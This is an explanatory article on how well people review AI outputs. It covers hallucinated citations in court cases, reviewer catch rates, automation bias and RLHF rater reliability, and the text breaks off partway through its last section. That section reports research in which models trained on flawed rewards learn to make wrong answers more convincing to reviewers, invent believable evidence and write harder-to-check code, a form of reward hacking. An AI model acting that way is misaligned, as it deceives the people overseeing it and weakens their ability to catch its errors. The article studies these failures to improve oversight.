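# Human review of AI outputs: when people catch errors, when they miss them, and who does the work

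## What human review is, and how its success is measured

In human review of AI outputs, people judge what an AI system produces, either while developers are building the system or after it has gone into use. Some reviewers are raters, also called annotators, whom companies pay to label data or judge a model's answers. Others are users, or professionals such as lawyers, doctors and programmers, who check an output before they rely on it. A process has a human in the loop when a person must judge an output before anyone trains on it or acts on it.

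Companies, courts and legislators count on that person to stop errors, but only measurement can show how many the person actually stops. Court filings are a good place to see the difference, because anyone can check a legal citation by looking up the case.

### Invented citations in court

Lawyers for Roberto Mata, who was suing the airline Avianca, filed a document in a New York federal court that cited several judicial decisions ChatGPT had made up. Steven Schwartz researched and wrote the document, but he could not practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed it. Judge Castel (2023), in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*, found that LoDuca had read it for style and grammar but had looked up none of the cases. LoDuca trusted Schwartz, with whom he had worked for more than twenty-five years.

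Schwartz looked up one of the decisions, "Varghese", and could not find it, but he cited it anyway. "I just never thought it could be made up," he testified. Avianca's lawyers alerted the court, listing seven decisions that they could not locate. The court then ran its own search and could not find several of them either. The text of "Varghese" that the court received was a poor forgery. It opens with a claim over a man's death, then describes a different man whom an airline had turned away from an overbooked flight. Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm.

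Two years later, invented cases got as far as a court order. A wife in Georgia asked a trial court to reopen her divorce case, and the court refused in an order that relied on two decisions that do not exist. The husband's lawyer, who had cited the same two cases in an earlier filing, appears to have prepared the order. The law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) pointed out that judges in many state courts commonly rely on lawyers to draft such orders. The wife's side found the fake cases and raised them on appeal. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, Judge Watkins (2025) threw out the order, sent the case back for a new hearing and fined the husband's lawyer $2,500, the most the law allows. Of the 15 citations in that lawyer's appeal brief, 11 were either invented or irrelevant to the point. The appeal court did not determine who or what had put the fake cases into the order, and it could only speculate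 that AI had written the brief.

The same appeal court faced the problem again in June 2026, in *Henry County Schools v. Grant*. Berman (2026) reports in *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake* that the order under appeal was again a lawyer's draft containing a hallucination, which is a fluent but false output.

Each of these documents had a reviewer, and the Georgia orders had at least two, a lawyer and a judge. Checking would have been easy, and Schwartz himself knew of free websites that display a decision when someone types in its citation. In both *Mata* and *Shahid*, the opposing side had a reason to doubt the citations, looked for the cases, and caught the errors.

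### Where people check AI systems

People review AI outputs at several stages, and lawyers and judges do so at the last one. During training, raters label examples or say which of two answers is better, and in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) developers use those ratings to push a model towards outputs that people rate highly. Before release, testers and subject experts try the system on tasks and judge the results. Once it is in use, someone may have to read or approve each output. A rater's error can shape every answer the model later gives, so it can spread further than a lawyer's error, which usually affects one filing.

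Human judgment remains common even for AI agents, models that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a command line. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and 306 survey responses from people who build agents, 86 of them about systems already in production or in a pilot. It reports that 74% of deployed agents depend primarily on human evaluation. But only 31 respondents answered that question, so 74% is about 23 people. They could also tick several methods, and 52% ticked evaluation by another AI model. The answers therefore show that most of these teams use human checking, but not quite that they depend on it more than on anything else. The sample also leans towards the researchers' own professional networks, and the survey closed in October 2025.

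In interviews, teams described how they check outputs. During development, they had experts write test questions and validate answers. In production, people often made the final decision. At one company, for example, an agent recommends fixes for live software systems and engineers carry them out. Teams that used an AI judge sent experts the outputs on which the judge had low confidence. Two of these teams also had experts check a random sample of the high-confidence outputs. Without that sample, nobody would learn about errors that the judge passes with high confidence. Many teams had no quick automatic signal that an output was wrong. One, whose agent helps clinicians obtain insurance approvals, learned of mistakes only later, through financial losses or delays for patients.

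### Catch rate, miss and false alarm

A reviewer can go wrong in two ways. A *miss* is a wrong output that the reviewer passes, and a *false alarm* is a correct output that the reviewer flags as wrong. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer flags. Write p for the share of all outputs that are wrong, c for the catch rate and f for the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of correct outputs that the reviewer flags. If someone then corrects or discards every wrong output that the reviewer has flagged, the share of wrong outputs left is

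p(1 − c)

and the share of flags that point to a real error is

pc / (pc + (1 − p)f).

Suppose a reviewer with a catch rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 5% reads 1,000 outputs. If 2% of the outputs are wrong, the reviewer flags 12 of the 20 errors and misses 8. The reviewer also flags 49 of the 980 correct outputs, so 12 of the 61 flagged outputs are actually wrong. The table repeats the calculation for a system with a higher error rate and one with a lower error rate.

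| Share of outputs wrong | Errors in 1,000 | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 120 | 80 | 40 | 75% |
| 2% | 20 | 12 | 8 | 49 | 20% |
| 0.2% | 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 50 | 2.3% (about 1 in 43) |

The reviewer is equally skilled in the top and bottom rows. Only the system differs, and that changes how often a flag is correct. A colleague who receives this reviewer's flags has good reason to act on them in the top row's case, but in the bottom row's case will find nothing wrong 42 times out of 43.

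A catch rate quoted alone can therefore mislead, and a reviewer can also raise it just by flagging more. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, separates how well people tell errors from correct outputs from how readily they flag. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to tests in which candidates check AI-assisted work. The theory measures discrimination as d′ = z(c) − z(f), where c is the catch rate, f is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. The reviewer in the example has a d′ of about 1.9. Someone with the same d′ and a lower threshold for flagging could catch 80% of errors, but with a false-alarm rate of about 15%. With 20 errors in 1,000 outputs, this second reviewer catches 16 instead of 12 and wrongly flags about 140 correct outputs instead of 49. Whether that is better depends on how serious a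 miss is compared with a false alarm. Because a test that counts only the errors caught "rewards suspicion", the paper proposes placing true but surprising statements among the errors and scoring those as well.

Papers differ in the terms they use. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which is about people who receive advice from an AI system, uses "false alarm" to mean accepting incorrect advice, in other words a miss. Other papers call a miss a false positive, meaning a false approval. It helps to check which event each study counted before comparing their figures.

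### Why better models make reviewing less rewarding

Developers are working towards the situation in the bottom row of the table, which is dull for the reviewer. Suppose each output takes five minutes to check, so 1,000 outputs take about 83 hours. If 2% of outputs are wrong, the reviewer finds an error about every seven hours. If 0.2% are wrong, the reviewer finds one about every 69 hours, with about fifty false alarms per 1,000 outputs.

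That assumes a fixed catch rate, but the rate may well change. Naito (2026) argues in *Flow-by-Flow* that higher accuracy reduces the effort of judging an output, but largely because reviewers skip part of the work. When errors are rare, people check less and miss a disproportionate share of them. Naito writes the number of undetected errors as Vp(1 − d), where V is the volume of outputs, p is the error rate, and d is the detection rate, which is the same as c. A better model reduces p, but it may also reduce d, and it increases V if it leads people to produce more.

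Better models do not leave more errors behind in a given batch. In the example, the better system leaves 2 errors in 1,000 outputs without any review, while the worse system leaves 8 after review. But if people respond to the better system by using it for 10,000 outputs, it makes 20 errors. A reviewer who still catches 60% of them leaves 8, the same number as with the worse system, and one whose catch rate has fallen to 30% leaves 14.

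Higher volume also leaves less time for each item. Naito's condition for real review is V × L ≤ C, where V is the volume of outputs, L is the reviewer time that one output needs and C is the reviewer time available. When volume exceeds that limit, reviewers either leave some outputs unread or read each one less thoroughly. Naito presents the condition as an uncalibrated hypothesis, though some evidence is consistent with it. When a promotion cuts the hours patent examiners may spend on each application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less often valid. Something similar to the court cases has also happened in peer review. By one estimate that Naito cites, about one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, and at USENIX Security contained at least two references that were probably hallucinated.

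### Two reviewers and the question of independence

An organisation worried about missed errors may add a second reviewer. If each reviewer catches 60% of errors and their misses are independent (one missing an error doesn't make the other more or less likely to miss it), then both miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of errors, and the pair catches 84%.

That is a strong assumption, because some errors are hard for everybody. Suppose half the errors are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer catches 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. Each reviewer still catches 60% overall. Together they miss 1% of the easy errors and 49% of the hard ones, or 25% of all errors, so the pair catches 75%. If two reviewers always miss the same errors, the pair catches 60%, and the second reviewer adds nothing except false alarms. Even when their misses are independent, a second reviewer raises the false alarm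 rate from 5% to almost 10% if a flag from either person counts and their false alarms are independent too.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), an analysis of AI systems that write, defend and test software, gives the general rule. The chance that two parties both fail on an item equals the product of their average failure rates plus the covariance of their failure rates across items, which measures how far the items that are hard for one are also hard for the other. In the example with easy and hard errors, the covariance is 0.09, which raises the chance that both fail from 16% to 25%. The rule goes back to Eckhardt and Lee's 1985 model of how separately written programs fail together. Knight and Leveson later tested the idea on 27 programs written independently to one specification and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would allow. Ghanem's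 explanation is that people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same hard places.

The rule applies to a person checking a machine as well as to two people checking the same work. Ghanem expects a human reviewer and a model to share fewer blind spots than two similar models do, but says this must be measured for each pair. A person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer an independent check, so Ghanem would have reviewers record their own judgment first. A judge who signs a lawyer's draft order is in much the same position, since the draft already supplies the conclusion and the cases meant to support it.

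### Automation bias and automation complacency

Concern about people who supervise machines arose long before chatbots, in factories, power plants and cockpits where automatic controls took over the routine work and left a person to watch. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) wrote mainly about process industries such as chemical production, with some examples from aircraft. Bainbridge argued that designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks they could not automate. One of these is to monitor the automatic system and step in when it fails.

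Bainbridge gave several reasons why people do this badly. Studies of vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Skills also fade when operators no longer practise them. Bainbridge wrote that the operator has "an impossible task" if a company installs a computer because its decisions are better than a person's, since even an attentive person then has no sound basis for saying which decisions to reject.

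Not all of this applies to reading AI outputs. The half-hour limit concerns watching a nearly static display, while a lawyer reading a brief is active and can set the pace. Other points fit rather well. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", but an invented case with a plausible name, court and page number is hard to notice. Bainbridge also cited a study in which computer aid made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer on top of their other work.

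Later researchers settled on two terms. *Automation complacency* is checking a machine less closely because it has usually been right, and *automation bias* is following a machine's output when the available evidence contradicts it. Researchers had mostly studied the two separately until Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both and proposed a common explanation based on attention. They found that complacency appears when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. On this account, complacency is partly an understandable way of allocating effort, because a busy person takes attention away from whatever seems to need it least. According to Ghanem's summary of their review, experts show the effect as well as novices, training and instruction do little to reduce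 it, and people become vigilant again when the machine's reliability varies.

Schwartz's search for "Varghese" is close to a textbook case of automation bias. His failed search was evidence that the decision did not exist, but he explained it away by supposing that the case might be unpublished or hard to obtain. The court could not establish whether he ran the search before the first filing or only before a later affidavit. Bias also does not fully explain the lawyers' conduct, because Castel found that both had acted in bad faith, consciously avoiding the truth and making misleading statements to the court. LoDuca's failure looks more like complacency, though he trusted a colleague rather than a machine.

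### Measuring a reviewer

Calculating a catch rate requires knowing which outputs were wrong. Organisers usually score reviewers against *gold labels*, which are answers they treat as correct. Several of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed kept "golden" sets of questions and answers, which they extended over time with material from users and with expert review. The people who write gold labels can make mistakes, and when a label is wrong, a reviewer who gets the item right is marked as wrong.

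When errors are rare, measuring a reviewer's catch rate on natural errors takes a lot of expert labeling. At an error rate of 0.2%, experts would have to label about 10,000 outputs to find 20 errors. It takes much less work to plant 20 known errors, called *seeded errors*, among ordinary outputs and count how many the reviewer flags. A reviewer who flags 12 of the 20 has a measured catch rate of 60%, although with so few items the true rate could plausibly be from about 39% to 78%. With even fewer seeded errors, a reviewer may catch all of them by luck. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends adding half a point to the number of catches and one to the number of errors, which turns three out of three into 87.5%.

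A seeded catch rate also carries over to real work only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. Ghanem proposes testing this by dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the system's own errors by the miss rate on errors planted independently. A ratio of 1 means the planted errors are a fair stand-in, while a ratio of 2 means the reviewer misses real errors twice as often, so the seeded catch rate overstates how well the review works. Reviewers may also do worse when errors turn up once in 500 outputs than when one output in ten contains a planted error, because frequent errors keep people alert.

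Some people, including Ghanem, would plant errors to keep reviewers alert. Bainbridge warned against something similar in 1983, arguing that operators will not trust a system if someone has artificially raised its failure rate. Losing that trust is a serious problem for a plant operator who must act on the computer's signals within seconds. It is less clearly a problem for a reviewer whose job is to doubt the output, as long as the added doubt leads to more errors found and not just more false alarms. An organisation can check this by measuring how often reviewers flag correct outputs as well as how many planted errors they catch.

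## Paid raters comparing chatbot answers

Gold labels and seeded errors depend on someone knowing which outputs are wrong. Raters who compare chatbot answers usually have no answer key, because developers use the raters' choices to define a good answer.

### From a choice to a trained model

RLHF begins with a prompt, such as a question about whether two medicines are safe to take together. The chatbot writes two answers, and a rater picks the better one. On some projects the rater also records whether it is slightly or much better. Some raters instead rank several answers at once, which yields a choice for every pair.

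The developer then uses many of these choices to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and produces a number, the reward. Finally, the chatbot answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training software adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. No person needs to read the answers at this stage. The reward model applies what it learned from the raters, including their mistakes, to answers that none of them saw, and the chatbot may learn to exploit those mistakes.

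To get from choices to rewards, developers commonly use a formula for paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, gives the version for chatbot answers:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the rewards of the two answers, and P is the probability that a rater picks A. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 in A's favor gives 73%, and a gap of 2.20 gives 90%. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to both rewards does not change P. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula gives high probabilities to the choices raters made. For a single pair, if raters pick A in a share P of comparisons, the estimated gap is ln(P / (1 − P)).

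### Random clicks and shared biases

Suppose A is the better answer and careful raters pick it 90% of the time, which means a reward gap of 2.20. If a fifth of all ratings are random clicks, half of which land on A, then A's share falls to 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%, and the estimated gap falls to 1.52. A still gets the higher reward, and if five of these raters vote, the majority picks A 96% of the time.

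Random clicks by raters shrink large estimated gaps between answers more than small ones. If a fifth of the ratings are random, no answer can win more than 90% of its comparisons, so the estimated gap cannot exceed 2.20 in log-odds, even when the losing answer is disastrous.

A bias that many raters share does more harm. Suppose answer A is correct but cautious, and answer B is wrong but confident. A quarter of the raters check the facts and pick A 90% of the time. The rest go by tone and pick A only 30% of the time. A's share is then 45%, the estimated gap is −0.20, and training favours the wrong answer. Hiring more raters makes this worse, because B wins a majority vote 59% of the time with five raters and 84% with 101.

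### How often raters agree

Without an answer key, developers often judge the quality of ratings by how often raters agree. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs.

Two people tossing coins would agree half the time, so researchers often report kappa, which is (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. For these experts, kappa was (0.714 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.43. It was higher for reports on law and regulation (0.50) than for reports on the arts (0.35).

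The raters in the random-click example, who pick A 82% of the time, would agree with each other 70% of the time, close to the experts' figure. Raters who pick the wrong answer 82% of the time would agree just as often, so agreement shows that raters are consistent but not that they are right.

How often raters agree varies a good deal with the task. *TaP* (2025) reports close to 80% agreement on 300 pairs of answers. In *AttuneBench* (2026), where three raters judged replies in emotional conversations, pairs of raters agreed 57.6% of the time on average, and kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, ranged from −0.02 to 0.23. Raw percentages are hard to compare when the number of options differs. *SocialArena* (2026) gave three raters four labels to choose from, and all three agreed on 39% of items, compared with the 6% that random choices would give.

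When nearly every item gets the same label, kappa can be low even though reviewers almost always agree. In *PairPref* (2026), one person approved all 200 items in a check and another approved 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the items, but chance agreement was also 99.5%, so kappa was 0. For anyone looking for rare errors, that kappa is more useful than the 99.5% agreement, because two reviewers who approve nearly everything will agree almost perfectly even if they miss the errors.

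Raters also sometimes disagree with their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people judged 75 pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of cases. The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, and some of the changes were to "about the same" rather than to the other answer.

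Raters may disagree because an item is ambiguous, because their tastes differ, or because of how the task is worded. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tried to find out which matters most. They had 33 graduate students judge pairs of answers to 720 prompts, taken from a dataset released by the AI company Anthropic. In one format, the students rated each answer from 1 to 5. In the other, they chose the better answer and said how much better it was. The same two students judged each item in both formats, at different times.

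Dsouza and Kovatchev found no sign that choices are more reliable than ratings, although developers usually ask for choices because they believe this. The students' agreement, measured by a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for choices. The students disagreed about mostly different items in each format. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if the two students' scores were at least three points apart, which happened about 10% of the time with ratings and 13% with choices. The overlap between the two sets of ambiguous items was only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Dsouza and Kovatchev concluded that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the items.

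The items do seem to matter somewhat, since two unrelated sets of that size would overlap by only 0.1 or a little more. Wording is also hard to separate from ordinary inconsistency, because no student did the same format twice. A student's preferences in the two formats matched 60% of the time, not far below the 68% in the three-day retest, where the format stayed the same. Dsouza and Kovatchev also name the choice of annotators as a cause, but they tested this by comparing the students with small language models, so the result is little evidence about which people disagree.

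### Confident answers and missed factual errors

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) looked for a bias that raters share, like the trust in a confident tone in the example above. In their first experiment, one group of online raters checked 900 outputs for ten kinds of error, and a different group scored each output's overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

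In the second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave five models hidden instructions to answer in a particular style, such as cautiously and uncertainly, or authoritatively and persuasively. Raters marked errors in 1,500 outputs and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then carefully checked 300 outputs themselves to provide gold labels.

The table shows how often each side found a factual error, excluding outputs in which the model refused to answer. If the 300 outputs are typical, dividing the first figure by the second gives an upper limit on the share of errors the raters caught. The true share may be lower because some of the raters' marks may be false alarms.

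| Style of answer | Raters found an error | Researchers found an error | Highest possible catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

Assertive answers contained the most errors by the researchers' count, and the raters found the fewest in them. The catch rates are rough because the researchers checked about 60 outputs per style and found fewer than 20 errors in each. The percentage of outputs in which raters found errors fell as the tone became more confident, and it is based on about 300 outputs per style before refusals. The raters were paying attention, because when Hosking and colleagues inserted an answer to a different question, raters scored it lower than the answer next to it more than 97% of the time. Checking a fact takes longer than noticing that an answer is off topic, and a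 rater's pay and time limits affect how much checking is worthwhile.

The models in that experiment date from 2023 and were far weaker than today's, so the error rates are out of date. The bias persists, at least in reward models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports a test with pairs of wrong answers, one stated directly and the other with some uncertainty. A good reward model should score the uncertain one higher, but every model in the test tended to favour the direct one. The paper also describes an adjustment that reduced this bias in all of them.

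Other surface features are also associated with high ratings. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people said what they value in AI answers and then scored 29,347 answers from 21 models. Length, formatting and refusal wording tracked the scores at least as closely as text measures of the qualities people had been asked about, such as being factual.

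Those text measures are crude, so this result does not show that people care more about length than about facts. When Chen and colleagues instead used other participants' opinions of each model, people who valued a quality did give higher scores to models with a reputation for it. Raters may well reward the accuracy they perceive, but an answer that only sounds accurate could still mislead them.

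### Whether a rating expresses a preference

The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that raters have preferences, even if they express them unreliably. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many ratings do not reflect a genuine preference. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when Philip Converse found that many people gave almost random answers when interviewers repeated a political question months later.

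They place ratings on a spectrum from *non-attitudes* to *genuine preferences*. Non-attitudes are answers that people without an opinion give to be cooperative. *Constructed preferences* fall in between, and people form them on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Genuine preferences stay stable over time and under different wording, and they predict what people do. Ghafouri and colleagues add a category for *measurement artifacts*, where the rater has misread the answer or misunderstood the task. One example is a score of 91 for a reply that only repeated the user's words.

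Four proposed checks test whether a rater is consistent. A developer can show the same item again later, reword it, swap the order of the answers, or compare the rater's verdicts on different items that involve the same value. These checks would not reveal that one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, because both raters could be consistent.

In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges that the same person had scored. In 136 of them (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One participant scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers then classified the 44 cases in which the prompt, answer and model were identical, judging 25 to be non-attitudes and 14 to be constructed preferences. They counted a case as a non-attitude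 largely because they could think of no reason to have a preference about it, as with a greeting. But participants saw answers from up to four models together, so the greeting's score may have varied with the quality of the other answers.

The paper also states that the typical PRISM participant gave conflicting scores on 56% of similar pairs. This figure appears to come from a much larger pool of about 44,000 pairs with similar prompts. Pairing the answers that participants saw together for a single prompt already gives around 40,000 pairs. Most of these "conflicts" may therefore be people giving different scores to different answers, as they were supposed to.

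The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent and found that a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded request for much the same thing.

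Ghafouri and colleagues claim that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts and moves mean ratings by over 13 points, but the paper's appendix supports smaller effects. They split the raters into a more and a less consistent half, drew samples of five raters, and called a prompt harmful if most of the five scored it above 50. The label changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when they used only the more consistent half, and for 11 when they used only the less consistent half. The 18.6% matches the two counts added together. The 13 points are the difference between the two halves, so dropping one half would move the overall mean by about 6.6 points.

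Even 11.3% is probably high for ordinary data, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts. Dropping a random half of the raters would also flip the result on some of those prompts.

Ghafouri and colleagues' measure of inconsistency is a bigger problem because it does not use repeated ratings. It compares how much a rater's scores vary across different prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across random groups of prompts. Five prompts on self-harm might include some from people seeking help and others asking for methods. A rater who gives all five a 90 looks consistent, while one who gives them 5, 20, 40, 70 and 95 looks inconsistent but may have read them more carefully. The less consistent raters also gave lower harm ratings overall, as one would expect if some of them were separating mild requests from severe ones.

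### Noise or a difference in values

Many researchers would object to filtering even with a better score, because they want to preserve disagreement. They favour *pluralistic alignment*, building AI that reflects a range of human values. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites earlier work in which people judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their disagreement persisted as researchers collected more ratings, and noise alone could not explain it. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of data annotation, warns that a project can raise its agreement score by removing the people who differ. This risk is greatest for small groups. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) describes an argument from hate-speech research that the majority may be systematically wrong about a statement when few raters belong to the group it targets.

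It is harder to say how much of the disagreement reflects real differences between raters. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online toxicity rated prompts as more harmful, while raters who were male, liberal or more educated gave lower ratings. The traits they measured, including these, explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the analysis included combinations of traits, while features of the prompts explained 27%.

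In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 20 people in Malaysia judge whether answers to 107 prompts were acceptable, with three people judging three answers for each prompt. On 79% of the prompts, at least two answers had majority support, so a method that rewards a single winner would discard an answer most people accepted. The paper's example is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. But participants accepted 65% of all answers, and accepting answers at random at that rate would have produced the same pattern on about 80% of prompts. Participants' written reasons are better evidence of real differences than the 79% figure.

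Ghafouri and colleagues have a fair reply to the charge that filtering out inconsistent raters silences minorities. Their repeat checks measure whether raters agree with themselves, so someone who consistently holds an unpopular view would pass. They also found that demographic and psychological traits barely predict who is inconsistent. A filter could still leave a viewpoint underrepresented without targeting a demographic group. In *PluriHarms*, it would remove many of the more permissive raters, some of whom may hold their views consistently.

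Repeated ratings could largely distinguish disagreement between raters from inconsistency within each rater. Suppose raters pick A over B in 70% of comparisons. Perhaps 70% of them firmly prefer A and 30% firmly prefer B, or perhaps nobody has a firm view and each rater picks A 70% of the time. In both cases, the estimated reward gap is 0.85 and two raters agree 58% of the time. But if the same people judged the pair again, raters with firm views would repeat their choice every time, and raters without them would do so only 58% of the time.

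Dsouza and Kovatchev's experiment with students was a rough version of this test. Agreement (kappa) was 0.50 between a student's preferences in the two formats, and about 0.4 between different students in the same format. This suggests some stable personal taste and a lot of noise, though the change of format probably lowered the first figure. People's general wishes for how an AI should behave seem steadier. In *PRISM-X* (2026), 92% of 530 returning PRISM participants agreed that their description of those wishes still represented their preferences after about 22 months. However, they were shown the old description, and endorsing it is easier than giving an answer the same score twice.

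Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items. By their estimate, 500 repeats at $0.50 each would add $250 to a $5,000 project. Repeated items would help a developer distinguish a rater who consistently disagrees with others from one who clicks at random. They would not identify a rater who trusts confident wrong answers, because that rater may well make the same choice both times.

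## The dispute over whether training teaches models to mislead raters

Developers train chatbots to win raters' approval, so raters who trust confident wrong answers can do harm beyond their own mistaken ratings. A chatbot can win approval by giving better answers or by making its wrong answers harder to recognise. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that ordinary training made wrong answers more convincing without making the models more accurate. Another team later found serious faults in how Wen and Zhong's team had trained its models, and the two teams disagree about how much of the result still holds.

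### Three rewards

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards. The *true reward* is whether an output is correct. The *human reward* is whether a person with limited time judges it correct. The *training reward* is the score that training maximises, which usually comes from a reward model.

Suppose the reward model was trained on ratings from people who tend to approve answers that quote statistics. Training then makes such answers more common, whether or not the statistics are real, and people approve more of the new answers because they quote statistics. The training reward and the human reward both rise, while the true reward stays the same.

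Most known cases of *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure, are easier to notice than outputs that mislead people. Wen and colleagues mention a summarising system whose summaries scored well on an automatic measure but were barely readable, as anyone who read one could see. But if a model's outputs fool both the reward model and people, a developer who spot-checks them will conclude that the model has improved.

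### The experiment

Wen and colleagues chose two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, the model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed every test in a set of about 34.

They used two training rewards for reading. One came from a reward model trained on people's judgments of answers and arguments on this task. The other came from a general reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the students who would later review the programs, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. The reward's correlation with reviewers'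 verdicts was 0.59, slightly below the correlation between two reviewers' verdicts (0.63).

The researchers then hired people to judge outputs from before and after training, on 250 questions per task. For reading, 35 freelancers had three minutes per question, though the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and would take most people about 15 minutes to read. For programming, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. The reviewers did not know which model had produced an output. Correct verdicts paid more than wrong ones, with reading verdicts earning $3 if right and $1.50 if wrong.

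The table gives the results before and after training. Its last column shows misses, which the paper calls false positives.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Reviewers' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong outputs that reviewers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
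| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely changed the model's correctness. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that uses the result as evidence, reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points with the general reward. On programs, the reviewers' catch rate dropped from about 70% to 52%. Misses were counted only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a difference in question difficulty cannot explain the change.

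With the task-specific reward, reviewers were wrong more than half the time. The scoring contributed to this, because Wen and colleagues counted "not sure" as a rejection, and so as an error when the answer was correct. Approval rose by only 6 points while misses rose by 24, so reviewers probably also rejected more correct answers. They had become worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, not just more lenient.

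Reviewers also kept up their effort with the trained model. Those doing the reading task used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the students reviewing programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's (558 seconds against 540). The error rate went up for 71% to 90% of reviewers, depending on the setting. The evidence is weakest for programming, which had only ten reviewers and a p-value of 0.049.

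Wen and colleagues also looked at how wrong outputs got past reviewers. Both reading models invented evidence, but the trained model's was more believable and less likely to contradict itself. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, with fewer helper functions, so students relied more on running tests. In one example, a program from the trained model passed every test the reviewer wrote but 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, and its clearer structure made its error easy for reviewers to find.

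As a control, they trained models on the true reward, which gave credit only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. Correctness improved, and misses rose much less than with the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the choice of reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused most of the extra misses.

### Faults in the reading experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) first reran the reading experiment with the general reward, using the original code. As in the original experiment, the reward rose during training while accuracy slipped. But their trained models chose the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others.

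They traced this to the input. The code cut each story off after a few hundred tokens. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, classified about 86% to 88% of the shortened stories as lacking enough information to answer the questions. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the argument, without the story. It could score how plausible an argument sounded, but it could not check the argument against the text. So the model in training could rarely work out the right answer, and doing so would have earned it little extra reward.

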